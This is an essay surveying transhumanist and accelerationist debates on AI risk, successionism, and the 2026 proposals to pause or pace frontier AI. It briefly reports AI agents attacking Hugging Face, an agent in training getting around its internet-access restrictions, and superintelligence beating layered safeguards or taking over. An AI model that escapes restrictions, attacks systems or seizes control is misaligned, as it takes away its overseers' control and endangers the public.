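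Having many AIs might not help people either. The AIs could compete with one another without any of them protecting us, as rival empires often did in other people's countries. This claim seems the least certain of the four, and the choice of policy depends heavily on it. Someone who accepts the first three but expects plenty of warning would want strict testing and liability, and only someone who expects little or no warning would need a complete ban.

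### Four old friends

In the January debate, which also included Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, More asked Yudkowsky whether the danger came from today's language models or from any superintelligence. According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky said that any "black box", a system whose makers don't understand how it works, would lead to much the same result. He would reconsider only if they built something "very white box" with quite different technology. Even then he would not trust the people now in charge, because watching them handle black boxes had made him more pessimistic about everything else.

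More found the scenarios in Yudkowsky's book compelling as stories but thought their conclusion was preset. He also said that language models were reaching their limits, which looks less likely after METR's findings in the autumn. Regardless of the technology's limits, he thought that only an authoritarian world government could prevent AI development, and that such a government would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. In Bostrom's scheme, a government that froze progress for ever would count as a crunch.

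Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, took a middle position. He thinks that messy systems with unclear and changeable aims are more like human brains than Yudkowsky allows. Nobody can prove them safe, but several layers of imperfect protection might make them safe enough. If five safeguards each stop 90 per cent of dangerous actions and fail independently, only one dangerous action in 100,000 gets through. But over 100,000 attempts there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, and Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail. If the safeguards share a weakness, so that a system that can beat one can beat them all, the chance of each attempt succeeding rises towards one in ten.

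Yudkowsky answered that their book wasn't called "it might maybe possibly kill you". That restates his conclusion without showing that layers can't work. Layers probably do help against a system of roughly human ability, and they may give people time to learn more. They are much less reassuring against a system that can study them, choose when to act and try only once.

The group also discussed people who might use AI to do harm. Sandberg said that he had come alarmingly close to making a bioweapon with a language model's help, and he considered this a more concrete near-term danger than superintelligence. Yudkowsky quoted his own joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The joke illustrates a real problem. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if the requirement fell from 160 to 150 over fifteen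 years, the number of people who met it would grow from about 250,000 to 3.4 million.

Yudkowsky concluded that governments must bring both biology and AI under control. Others preferred what Mindplex calls a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI. Sandberg pointed out that antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses in check without any central authority, but that nobody would leave nuclear weapons to the market. He placed AI somewhere between the two. An immune system suits dangers that arrive often and do limited damage each time, because the defenders can adapt. It would work better against criminals with AI than against a superintelligence that could strike before anyone had developed a defence.

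Vita-More asked what would happen if someone broke the treaty. Yudkowsky imagined North Korea defying an agreement between America and China that nobody would build superintelligence. America and China would then bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, he said, because they would be "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". He would count that as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. Sandberg agreed that dull treaties are often powerful, but doubted that inspectors could keep track of AI as it came to need less hardware. Mark Miller, a computer scientist at the Foresight Institute, raises a different objection in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, which describes his long discussion with Yudkowsky. He thinks a pause would make it more likely that one superintelligence ends up dominating the world, which he considers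 the greatest danger.

The most surprising agreement was about uploading, which Sandberg has long championed. Yudkowsky suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people could alter one of their number, watch for changes, and proceed carefully until they could solve alignment. He has "some hope" for enhancing human intelligence because many people start out friendly, and others can judge whether they have stayed that way. He was more sceptical about merging with AI, which would bring the black box into the person. His alternative may be too optimistic as well. A hundred people would struggle to detect a slow change in someone much cleverer than themselves, and Vinge had worried about the competitive instincts that enhanced humans would inherit. But this alternative would let Yudkowsky support a ban on superintelligent AI without accepting a crunch.

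### Wood's activism and Prisco's welcome

David Wood's "singularity activism" falls between banning superintelligence and welcoming it. In *The Singularity Principles* (2022), he argues that a singularity could arrive within decades and could turn out wonderfully or terribly, and that people who see this should work to shape it now. He sets out 21 principles for developers and governments. One is to reject opacity, and another is to halt development if developers don't uphold the rest.

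If governments enforced those two strictly, they would stop much of today's AI research, since nobody fully understands how the leading models work. Developers could end Wood's halt, though, by making their systems easier to understand and verify. Yudkowsky expects that developers would fail to do this for a long time, and that officials would be under great pressure to pass them anyway. The two men therefore disagree more about whether existing institutions could recognise a safe project than about what one would look like.

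Giulio Prisco, a veteran transhumanist who apparently wrote Mindplex's report on the debate, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He suspects that every sufficiently complex system is partly a black box, including other people, who sometimes act contrary to our best understanding of them. He welcomes some misalignment as a source of progress, and he wants people to treat AIs as conscious persons and compromise with them. Vita-More has a similar idea, "bilateral alignment", which means giving some weight to a machine's preferences as well as its owner's.

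People can live with neighbours whose minds they can't inspect, partly because neighbours have similar needs and partly because no neighbour is strong enough to overpower everyone else. A superintelligence might have different needs and the strength to overpower humanity, and then people would have little to offer it in return for compromising. Prisco is less troubled by this than most people would be, because he regards AIs as humanity's "mind children" and believes the future belongs to them.

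## What do accelerationists want, and would they accept humanity's replacement?

Prisco also counts himself an effective accelerationist. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, he looked for reasons not to use the name and found none so far. But wanting AI to arrive quickly is different from wanting it to replace people. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Some accelerationists are successionists, and others hate the idea. One of the best-known successionists wants AI companies to stop racing.

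### How the movement began

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several people replied to ask what it was. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. *Forbes* later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, he described himself as having a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent". He and a few others had met in Twitter's audio chatrooms, where they discussed the meaning of life and bonded over their dislike of effective altruism and AI safety.

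The founders set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the investment firm a16z, then brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Its list of "patron saints" begins with Jezos and another e/acc founder, bayeslord. Together, the two texts argue that physics favours growth, that markets correct mistakes better than planners do, and that delaying AI costs lives.

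### Does physics favour growth?

The founders of effective accelerationism start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter driven by an external energy source can rearrange itself to absorb more energy. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy. They regard evolution, intelligence and capitalism as examples of this process. They therefore think effective accelerationists should follow the "will of the universe" by building larger and more intelligent civilisations that use more energy.

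The physics supports less than this. Put simply, one result that England uses is

entropy produced ≥ *k*_B × ln(*P*_forward / *P*_reverse)

where *k*_B is a constant of nature and the two *P*s are the chances of a process running forwards and backwards. If a molecule is a million times more likely to copy itself than to undo the copy, each copying must produce at least about 14 *k*_B of entropy on average. This is a minimum cost for processes that rarely run backwards. It doesn't follow that a process becomes more likely by producing more entropy. A burning library produces plenty of entropy and copies none of the books. England thinks some driven systems do tend to find arrangements that absorb more energy, but whether they do depends on the system.

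Even if the whole universe had such a tendency, people would need a reason to help it along. A reader of the *Notes* asked the founders to imagine a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines, because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to feed younger living things. The reader was raising an old objection, usually credited to David Hume, that facts about what happens can't by themselves establish what ought to happen. The founders also need to assume that whatever the universe tends towards is good. Hardly anyone believes this about cancer, and transhumanists have more reason than most to reject it, because they want to stop ageing.

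A better version of the argument treats growth as a matter of survival and doesn't appeal to will. Groups that find and use more energy tend to overwhelm groups that don't, so anyone who wants their values to last needs to keep up. This has some force, since countries that were slow to industrialise in the nineteenth century often had little say in what happened to them. But the argument gives people no reason to hurry if their rivals would agree to wait, and it counts strongly against building a competitor that could overwhelm them all.

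The physics also gives no reason to prefer this decade to the next century. Nearly all the free energy in the solar system is in the Sun, which will shine for about another five billion years, so a civilisation that hopes to capture it would lose almost nothing by starting a hundred years late. The argument also doesn't depend on who uses the energy, so a machine that killed everyone and then surrounded the Sun with solar panels would still satisfy the will of the universe.

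### Do markets correct mistakes better than planners?

The argument about markets has much better support. Friedrich Hayek used the example of tin to show that prices bring together knowledge no official could collect. When a tin mine closes, the price rises, and manufacturers on the other side of the world use less tin without knowing why. Andreessen relies on Hayek when he says that a central planner, far from both buyer and seller, "knows nothing".

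The *Notes* contain a biological version of the argument, based on the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. Suppose half an economy consists of firms growing at 1 per cent a year and half of firms growing at 3 per cent. Average growth is 2 per cent, and it rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster firms gain share. If the rates were 0 and 4 per cent, the average would start at the same level but rise four times as fast. Regulators who make firms more alike would therefore slow the firms' adaptation.

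This is a good reason to let many companies try different things. But "fitness" here only means growth, and a company can grow by selling something harmful. Prices also leave out dangers to people who are neither buying nor selling. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and calls innovation "inherently philanthropic" because everyone else gets the rest. But if a company's profits reflect so little of the good it does to strangers, they may also reflect very little of the harm.

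Competition can add to the danger. If ten companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of releasing an AI that kills everyone, the total chance is about 10 per cent a year. Customers can reward the safest company only if none of the others releases such an AI first.

A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the main disagreement with people who fear AI is over whether markets will align it. Markets probably do this to some extent, because customers abandon a chatbot that insults them, and businesses stop paying for an agent that deletes their files. But customers can only react to faults they notice, and a system might hide its faults until it was powerful. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports that Verdon gives an existential catastrophe from AGI "zero or near zero probability". Markets would justify that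 confidence only if they caught practically every dangerous system in time.

Economists who favour ending the pursuit of growth have the opposite complaint. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) find e/acc's "blind faith in markets" even more worrying than its faith in technology. They argue that companies competing to grow may train their AIs to pursue growth too, however much this harms people. That is a stronger point than their objection to governing a twenty-first-century technology by an eighteenth-century economic system, since the system's age doesn't matter much and courts are older.

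The *Notes* also object that officials can't control a complex, shifting system because they never have enough information. This is true of running an economy, but prohibiting something requires much less knowledge. Governments didn't need a model of the world economy to agree to keep the last official stocks of smallpox virus in two laboratories, one in America and one in Russia.

### Is delay a form of murder?

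Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asks in reply about the lives AI could end. Anyone who counts deaths from delay also has to count the deaths AI could cause, as Bostrom did.

The word "murder" also implies guilt. Murderers mean to kill, whereas an official who asks for another year of testing is usually trying to prevent deaths. If failing to produce a life-saving invention were murder, an investor who backed a video game when she could have backed a vaccine would be guilty too. Jezos is even less consistent about preventable deaths. Mother Jones quotes him calling charity a waste because, unlike a company, it doesn't sustain itself and grow. Yet charities that hand out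 malaria nets can save a child for several thousand dollars, without waiting for any new technology.

Andreessen is right that slow approval of useful AI can kill people. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, and computers that drove more safely than humans would save many of them. His argument is persuasive against rules that would delay all AI, but weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, because cars and cancer scanners don't need to be superintelligent. To argue against that ban, he would also have to claim, as Bostrom's calculation assumes, that superintelligence could prevent deaths that ordinary medicine and narrower AI could not.

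### Land's machine and Andreessen's

Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, a British philosopher whom he also lists among his patron saints. In the 1990s Land was a leading member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick. Ecstatic Integration describes the group as much darker than the Californian transhumanists of the time. It quotes Land as saying he has no interest in liberating the human species, only in "liberation of the means of production". In his 1994 essay "Meltdown", he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Land thinks capitalism is already a kind of intelligence that uses people to build itself and will eventually no longer need them.

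Andreessen takes the idea of the "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land but, unlike Land, writes that it is "not anti-human" and that "it serves us". He wants a population of 50 billion or more, calls people the ultimate resource, and says that humans will always be the masters of technology.

Andreessen and Land disagree about what will happen as well as what people should want. Markets have served people for centuries partly because businesses needed them as workers, and Andreessen thinks businesses always will. He argues that comparative advantage, David Ricardo's theory of trade, "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Ricardo showed that even someone who is better at everything gains by concentrating on what she does best and paying others to do the rest. But the theory doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. If companies can run as many copies as they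 like of an AI that does an accountant's work for ten cents an hour, nobody will pay a human accountant much more than that for the same work.

People could still live on shares, pensions or government payments, though Andreessen says a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". Without such payments, people who own nothing would depend on others' generosity, and owners would depend on courts and governments that no longer needed their labour or taxes. Land's future could therefore come about through ordinary business decisions, even if no one else wanted it.

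### What More accepts and rejects

Max More wrote an essay about e/acc in October 2024. In his summary of the essay, which Lifeboat reposted, he says that e/acc has unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism and that its founders misdescribe transhumanism. He rejects its instruction to follow the will of the universe but still finds the movement "more right than wrong".

Accelerationists certainly accept humanity's replacement in the *Notes*, which claim that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", in contrast to transhumanism, though transhumanists had been writing about uploaded minds for decades by then. The two movements also agree on much else, and Prisco says e/acc is really about everything the Extropians used to discuss on their mailing list. One odd difference is that the Extropians named themselves after a metaphorical opposite of entropy, whereas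 the founders of e/acc want civilisation to produce entropy faster.

More's own version is "long/acc", or longevity accelerationism, which would speed up the technologies that keep people alive. It gives a human reason for hurrying, and so avoids the cancer doctor's mistake. It also makes progress easier to judge, since a technology that used vast amounts of energy and killed its users would plainly have failed. More can want faster progress without expecting it, and in 2025 he began a series of essays on the obstacles he thinks will keep progress gradual.

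### Accelerationists in 2026

Many people stopped putting "e/acc" on their social media profiles after the initial enthusiasm, but the movement's supporters have gained political influence. Several prominent supporters, including Andreessen, backed Donald Trump in 2024. In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws. Verdon runs Extropic, which designs AI chips that use the random jitter of electrons to do calculations.

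On 1 January 2026, a16z reissued its podcast episode about the manifesto (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. O'Neill and colleagues write that accelerationist ideology is influencing AI development, though profit would probably push companies in the same direction without it.

### From Moravec's children to Faggella's successor

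The hope that machines will take over from people is much older than e/acc. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called future robots humanity's "mind children" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He thought culture had already become more important than genes in human inheritance, and that machines would carry culture on better than human bodies could. He expected people to help these children get started and then retire, as ordinary parents do. In *Robot* (1999), he expected taxes on fully automated companies to support people in this retirement for a time.

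Hugo de Garis, who designed artificial brains, expected a war over whether to build machines that could replace humanity. *The Artilect War* (2005) divides people into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would rather kill the Cosmists than risk human extinction. He predicted that the Terrans would have to strike before the machines became too strong, and that billions of people would die. De Garis still leaned towards the Cosmists, because he thought never building such machines would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

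Robin Hanson argues that AIs will be descendants of humanity, since people will make them and they will inherit much of human culture. He says our biological descendants a thousand years from now would probably also have habits and values that horrified us. He suspects that much of the fear of AI is fear of a strange future, along with a bias against descendants who look different.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in Shanghai in 2023 and recommended preparing for it rather than resisting it. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel two years later, he reasoned roughly as follows:

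1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can decide for everyone how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. The most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.
5. So AIs, or people augmented by AI, will eventually take over.

Someone could accept every premise of Sutton's argument and still be miserable about the conclusion. Sutton adds that people may choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, but his argument gives no reason to make that choice. The first premise also assumes that governments can't agree on a limit, but they could do that without agreeing about everything else. The fourth premise is doubtful among humans, since clever people often work for less clever ones, but it seems much more likely to hold across a gap in intelligence as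 large as the one between people and chimpanzees.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media business, describes a "worthy successor" to humanity as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. It should be conscious and keep discovering new kinds of value and new abilities. Faggella fears that companies in an arms race will build something unworthy, so he wants governments to restrain them. He shares Jezos's interest in a posthuman future but favors nearly the opposite policy.

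### Force, choice and merging

How acceptable succession is depends partly on how it happens. Machines might take over by force, as Yudkowsky fears, and even people who would welcome machines inheriting the universe usually don't want them to kill anyone to do it.

Humanity might also be replaced gradually if people have fewer children. If the whole world had the birth rate of some rich countries today, about 1.4 children per woman, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before. Eight billion people would become roughly 140 million after ten generations and 42,000 after thirty, which would take about nine hundred years. Humanity would almost have disappeared without anybody dying early. On a person-affecting view, it's hard to say who would have been wronged. It still matters why people had fewer children. A couple who simply prefer to have none are choosing freely,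 but that's less clear if they can't afford a home because machines have bid up the price of land.

People might instead merge with machines until there was no clear boundary between them. Whether this counts as replacement depends on whether the original people survive the changes. Sutton includes it as a form of succession, while many transhumanists would see it as people maturing.

### Does value depend on biology?

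The main argument for accepting succession can be put in five steps:

1. What makes a life valuable is what it contains, such as consciousness, pleasure, love and understanding, and not the material it is made of.
2. Machines could have more of these things than humans do.
3. A future that contains more of what is valuable is better.
4. So a future of machines could be better than a future of humans.
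5. So people should be willing to let machines replace them.

Most transhumanists accept the first step and think the second is possible. Someone who rejects functionalism won't accept the second step, and someone who holds a person-affecting view won't accept the third, because people who are never created lose nothing. But someone who accepts the first four steps needn't accept the last, because humans and machines could both have a future.

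There is plenty of room for both humans and machines. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so machines that used all the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving humanity its planet and its sunlight. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky compared this to asking a billionaire for $77, and argued that an indifferent superintelligence still wouldn't leave us the sunlight. He may be right, but a successor unwilling to give up a billionth of its energy to spare eight billion people would not be much of an improvement on them. Even if machine minds are valuable, successionists still need to explain why machines should have everything.

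The *Notes* call loyalty to the human form "anthropocentric" and predict that people will come to see it as they now see geocentrism. But geocentrism was a mistaken belief about how the planets move. A mother who cares more about her own children than about strangers' children isn't mistaken about anything, although her preference doesn't entitle her to harm the strangers. The founders also argue that humans would never have evolved if earlier species had feared their own successors. That's true, and it gives humans a good reason to be pleased about the past, but it would have given the earlier species little reason to welcome their replacement.

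### Would anyone be there?

If the successors weren't conscious, nobody would enjoy anything they built. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society of economic and technological marvels with no one left to benefit, which he compared to a Disneyland without children.

The founders of e/acc think consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain level, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Neither claim has much evidence. Plants capture several times as much energy as human civilisation uses, apparently without being conscious, so consciousness can't be necessary for success in thermodynamic terms. It may have been useful to animals for reasons that don't apply to computers. Scientific theories of consciousness also disagree about machines. On global workspace theory, which identifies consciousness with a way of sharing information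 across the brain, a computer could be conscious. On integrated information theory, a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness, however intelligently it behaved.

The same commenter on Jezos argues that he would not accept a murderous AI, because he has said that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This is a fair defence of his motives, but it makes his confidence about zombies much more important. If he is wrong about them, the policy he recommends could produce the outcome he thinks worst. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, and if people had already handed over control by the time someone invented one, they couldn't reverse the decision.

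### Would their values be worth anything?

Even if our successors were conscious, they might care about nothing that seems worthwhile. Suppose a machine fills the galaxy with trillions of contented minds that spend eternity counting grains of sand. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters should welcome this, but most people would think something had gone badly wrong.

Hanson replies that values always change. A Roman senator would be appalled by a modern democracy, but few people today think he should have been able to prevent it. Hanson adds that keeping future values close to present ones would require controlling everybody's descendants, which is also dangerous. This is a good argument against demanding that the future share our opinions. But the senator would still recognise friendship, curiosity and jokes, and could argue with us about the rest, so he would have more in common with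 us than with the sand-counters.

AIs trained on human writing may turn out to be more like us than that. If they do, it would be reasonable to view being succeeded by them more favourably, but also to want to know this before agreeing to it. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) gives a less flattering account of why some people don't wait. It describes a "doomer accelerationism" among people who expect AI to surpass humans at everything and have lost faith in humanity as the centre of value. If this is their reason, they have concluded that people are worth less because machines will be more capable, even though we don't usually think a person's life is worth less because a neighbour is cleverer.

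### Why most transhumanists can refuse

The people alive now also have claims that don't depend on how they compare with possible successors. Parents may hope their children will be better than they are, but the children aren't entitled to kill them for the inheritance. Someone who considers only the total value in the world has difficulty explaining why this would be wrong if the children would make better use of the money, and this is usually taken as an objection to that view.

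Transhumanists have an additional reason to insist on these claims, because most of them want to live to see this future themselves. Max More has spent much of his career arranging for people to be frozen after death in the hope that they can be revived. He, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky all hope for very long lives, and a machine that took over after they died wouldn't give them that, even if it was conscious, happy and kind.

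Their belief that minds don't need biology doesn't commit them to succession either. It implies that More could survive in a computer if someone copied his mind accurately enough, but not that he would survive in any machine that became intelligent. A transhumanist can therefore give machines full moral status, welcome them as neighbours and still refuse to be replaced by them. Prisco and the young Yudkowsky did accept replacement, but Prisco also believed that the machines are family, and Yudkowsky that they would know what was right.

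## Could the development of AI be slowed?

Anyone who refuses to be replaced by machines has a reason to slow their development. Vinge thought trying to slow it was hopeless, because anyone who stopped would lose to competitors who continued. Transhumanists debated the question at length in 2000, after Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*.

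### Joy, More and Kurzweil

Joy (2000) feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials, but he thought knowledge alone might one day be enough to release an engineered disease or a self-replicating machine. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

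Bill Joy considered defences and rejected them. Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body. He expected shields against the other technologies to be at least as dangerous as the threats.

Joy's main precedent was America's decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. American officials had realised that such weapons were hard to invent but easy for others to copy. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. America could accept the risk of cheating because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expects AI to determine who dominates the century would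 be much less willing to take that risk.

Joy thought verification would be difficult but not "unsolvable". He argued that the difficulty depends on how closely the forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. A nuclear test releases radioactivity that others can measure, whereas a laboratory making a weapon may look much like one making a vaccine. He also warned that races are hard to stop once they begin. The Manhattan Project physicists started work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, and they continued after Germany surrendered.

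Max More replied to Joy in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), complaining of Joy's "public show of ignorance" about earlier work on these dangers. More thought relinquishment was unrealistic because careless people would ignore a ban that careful people obeyed.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) was more sympathetic, and said he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention. He agreed with More that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. Nanotechnology, for example, came from many separate projects to make things smaller, so there was no single programme to cancel. But he accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment. Researchers could agree never to build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. They could also adopt Ralph Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", in which a machine carries no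 instructions for copying itself and has to get them from a secure central server.

AI companies have ended up with something similar, though mostly for commercial reasons. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

People still disagree about whether rivals would obey a ban, whether inspectors could recognise forbidden work, and whether anyone can give up the dangerous part of a technology and keep the rest. AI is in one respect easier to inspect than the laboratories Joy imagined, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. But better algorithms are ideas, which, as Joy pointed out, people can copy freely.

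### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, published an open letter in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused to pause. No leading company agreed to pause, no government imposed a moratorium, and by July Musk had announced his own AI company. The letter probably helped get politicians' attention, though. In November, 28 countries, including America and China, signed a declaration in England acknowledging that AI could do catastrophic harm.

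The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Under their proposal, companies could continue to make ordinary AI. Neither America nor China has adopted the ban.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that under the proposal America and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would move gradually towards superintelligence. Developers would disclose everything except their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), so that outsiders could check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the proposal's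 six authors, thought it was worth recommending the best policy even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

The same month, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, but need not stop training them. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

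Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, which is presumably one reason he says some kinds of coordination will need government support.

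In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow down? | For how long? | Who would enforce it? | What would end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Developers, or governments if they refused | Time, and agreed safety rules |
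| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No fixed time | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | The race to superintelligence | Until about 2040 | America, China and other powers | A gradual, inspected arrival |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The pace of improvement | Perhaps "an extra year or two" | Companies and evaluators, then governments | Safety work catching up |
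| Amodei, November 2026 | Using a new model to improve the next | 60 to 90 days per model | A law and a qualified agency | Time, unless the agency extends it |

Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that studying that period's models to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, whereas current models are a "gold mine". He is probably right that alignment researchers can learn more now. But governments could have used six months in 2023 to train inspectors and draft laws, neither of which requires a dangerous model. Researchers will also always learn more from better models than from weaker ones, so this argument can justify delaying a pause until it is too late.

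Gaining an extra year or two would require a much larger slowdown than Amodei's cautious wording suggests. If models would otherwise reach a critical level in one year, gaining one extra year would mean halving the pace of development, and gaining two would mean cutting it to a third.

### Who actually slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI was the first to stop some of its work. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, until it had better safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported soon after that the company had shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

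Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk also agreed, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't prevent a company from using a secret model to build a better one, which is one of the two dangers that changed Amodei's mind.

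The American government refused to slow AI development. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The White House got leading companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and it agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers were working inside Anthropic by mid-October. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company also waited 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea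 modelelor avansate* adds that Anthropic had moved some staff to safety and security and planned to move another hundred.

Both companies kept selling better models in the meantime. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released two more in November, the month it first sold shares to the public. So the companies have shown that they can interrupt their work, at least briefly, without going out of business, but not yet that these interruptions slow the whole industry.

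Congress may now try to slow the development of AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American AI legislation had largely stalled, but that the Democrats, who want to regulate AI, will control both houses from January. Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

### What would a waiting period do?

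Amodei compares his speed limit to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. If AI could build its own successor in two weeks, there could be 26 generations of models a year with no waiting period. A 14-day wait before each model started on the next would reduce that to 13, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to three or four.

If people and AI together still need six months to produce a new model, a 14-day wait makes each generation only about 8 per cent longer. The rule would therefore slow companies only slightly now, and would slow them most in an intelligence explosion, when people would most need time to study each model.

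Companies could weaken a waiting period for new models by making a bigger jump with each one, or by having older models continue the research during the wait. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a new model, because a company might otherwise improve one gradually and claim that it was the same model throughout.

### Would rivals carry on?

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several develop More's objection to Joy. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. If a moratorium exempted national security, work might also move from companies to armies, which would probably be more secretive and more interested in destructive uses.

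Events in the autumn of 2026 gave this objection some support. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay, points out that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay could use up much of a company's lead.

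Bostrom nevertheless finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no new agency, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger is clear by then, the competitor may agree to stop too.

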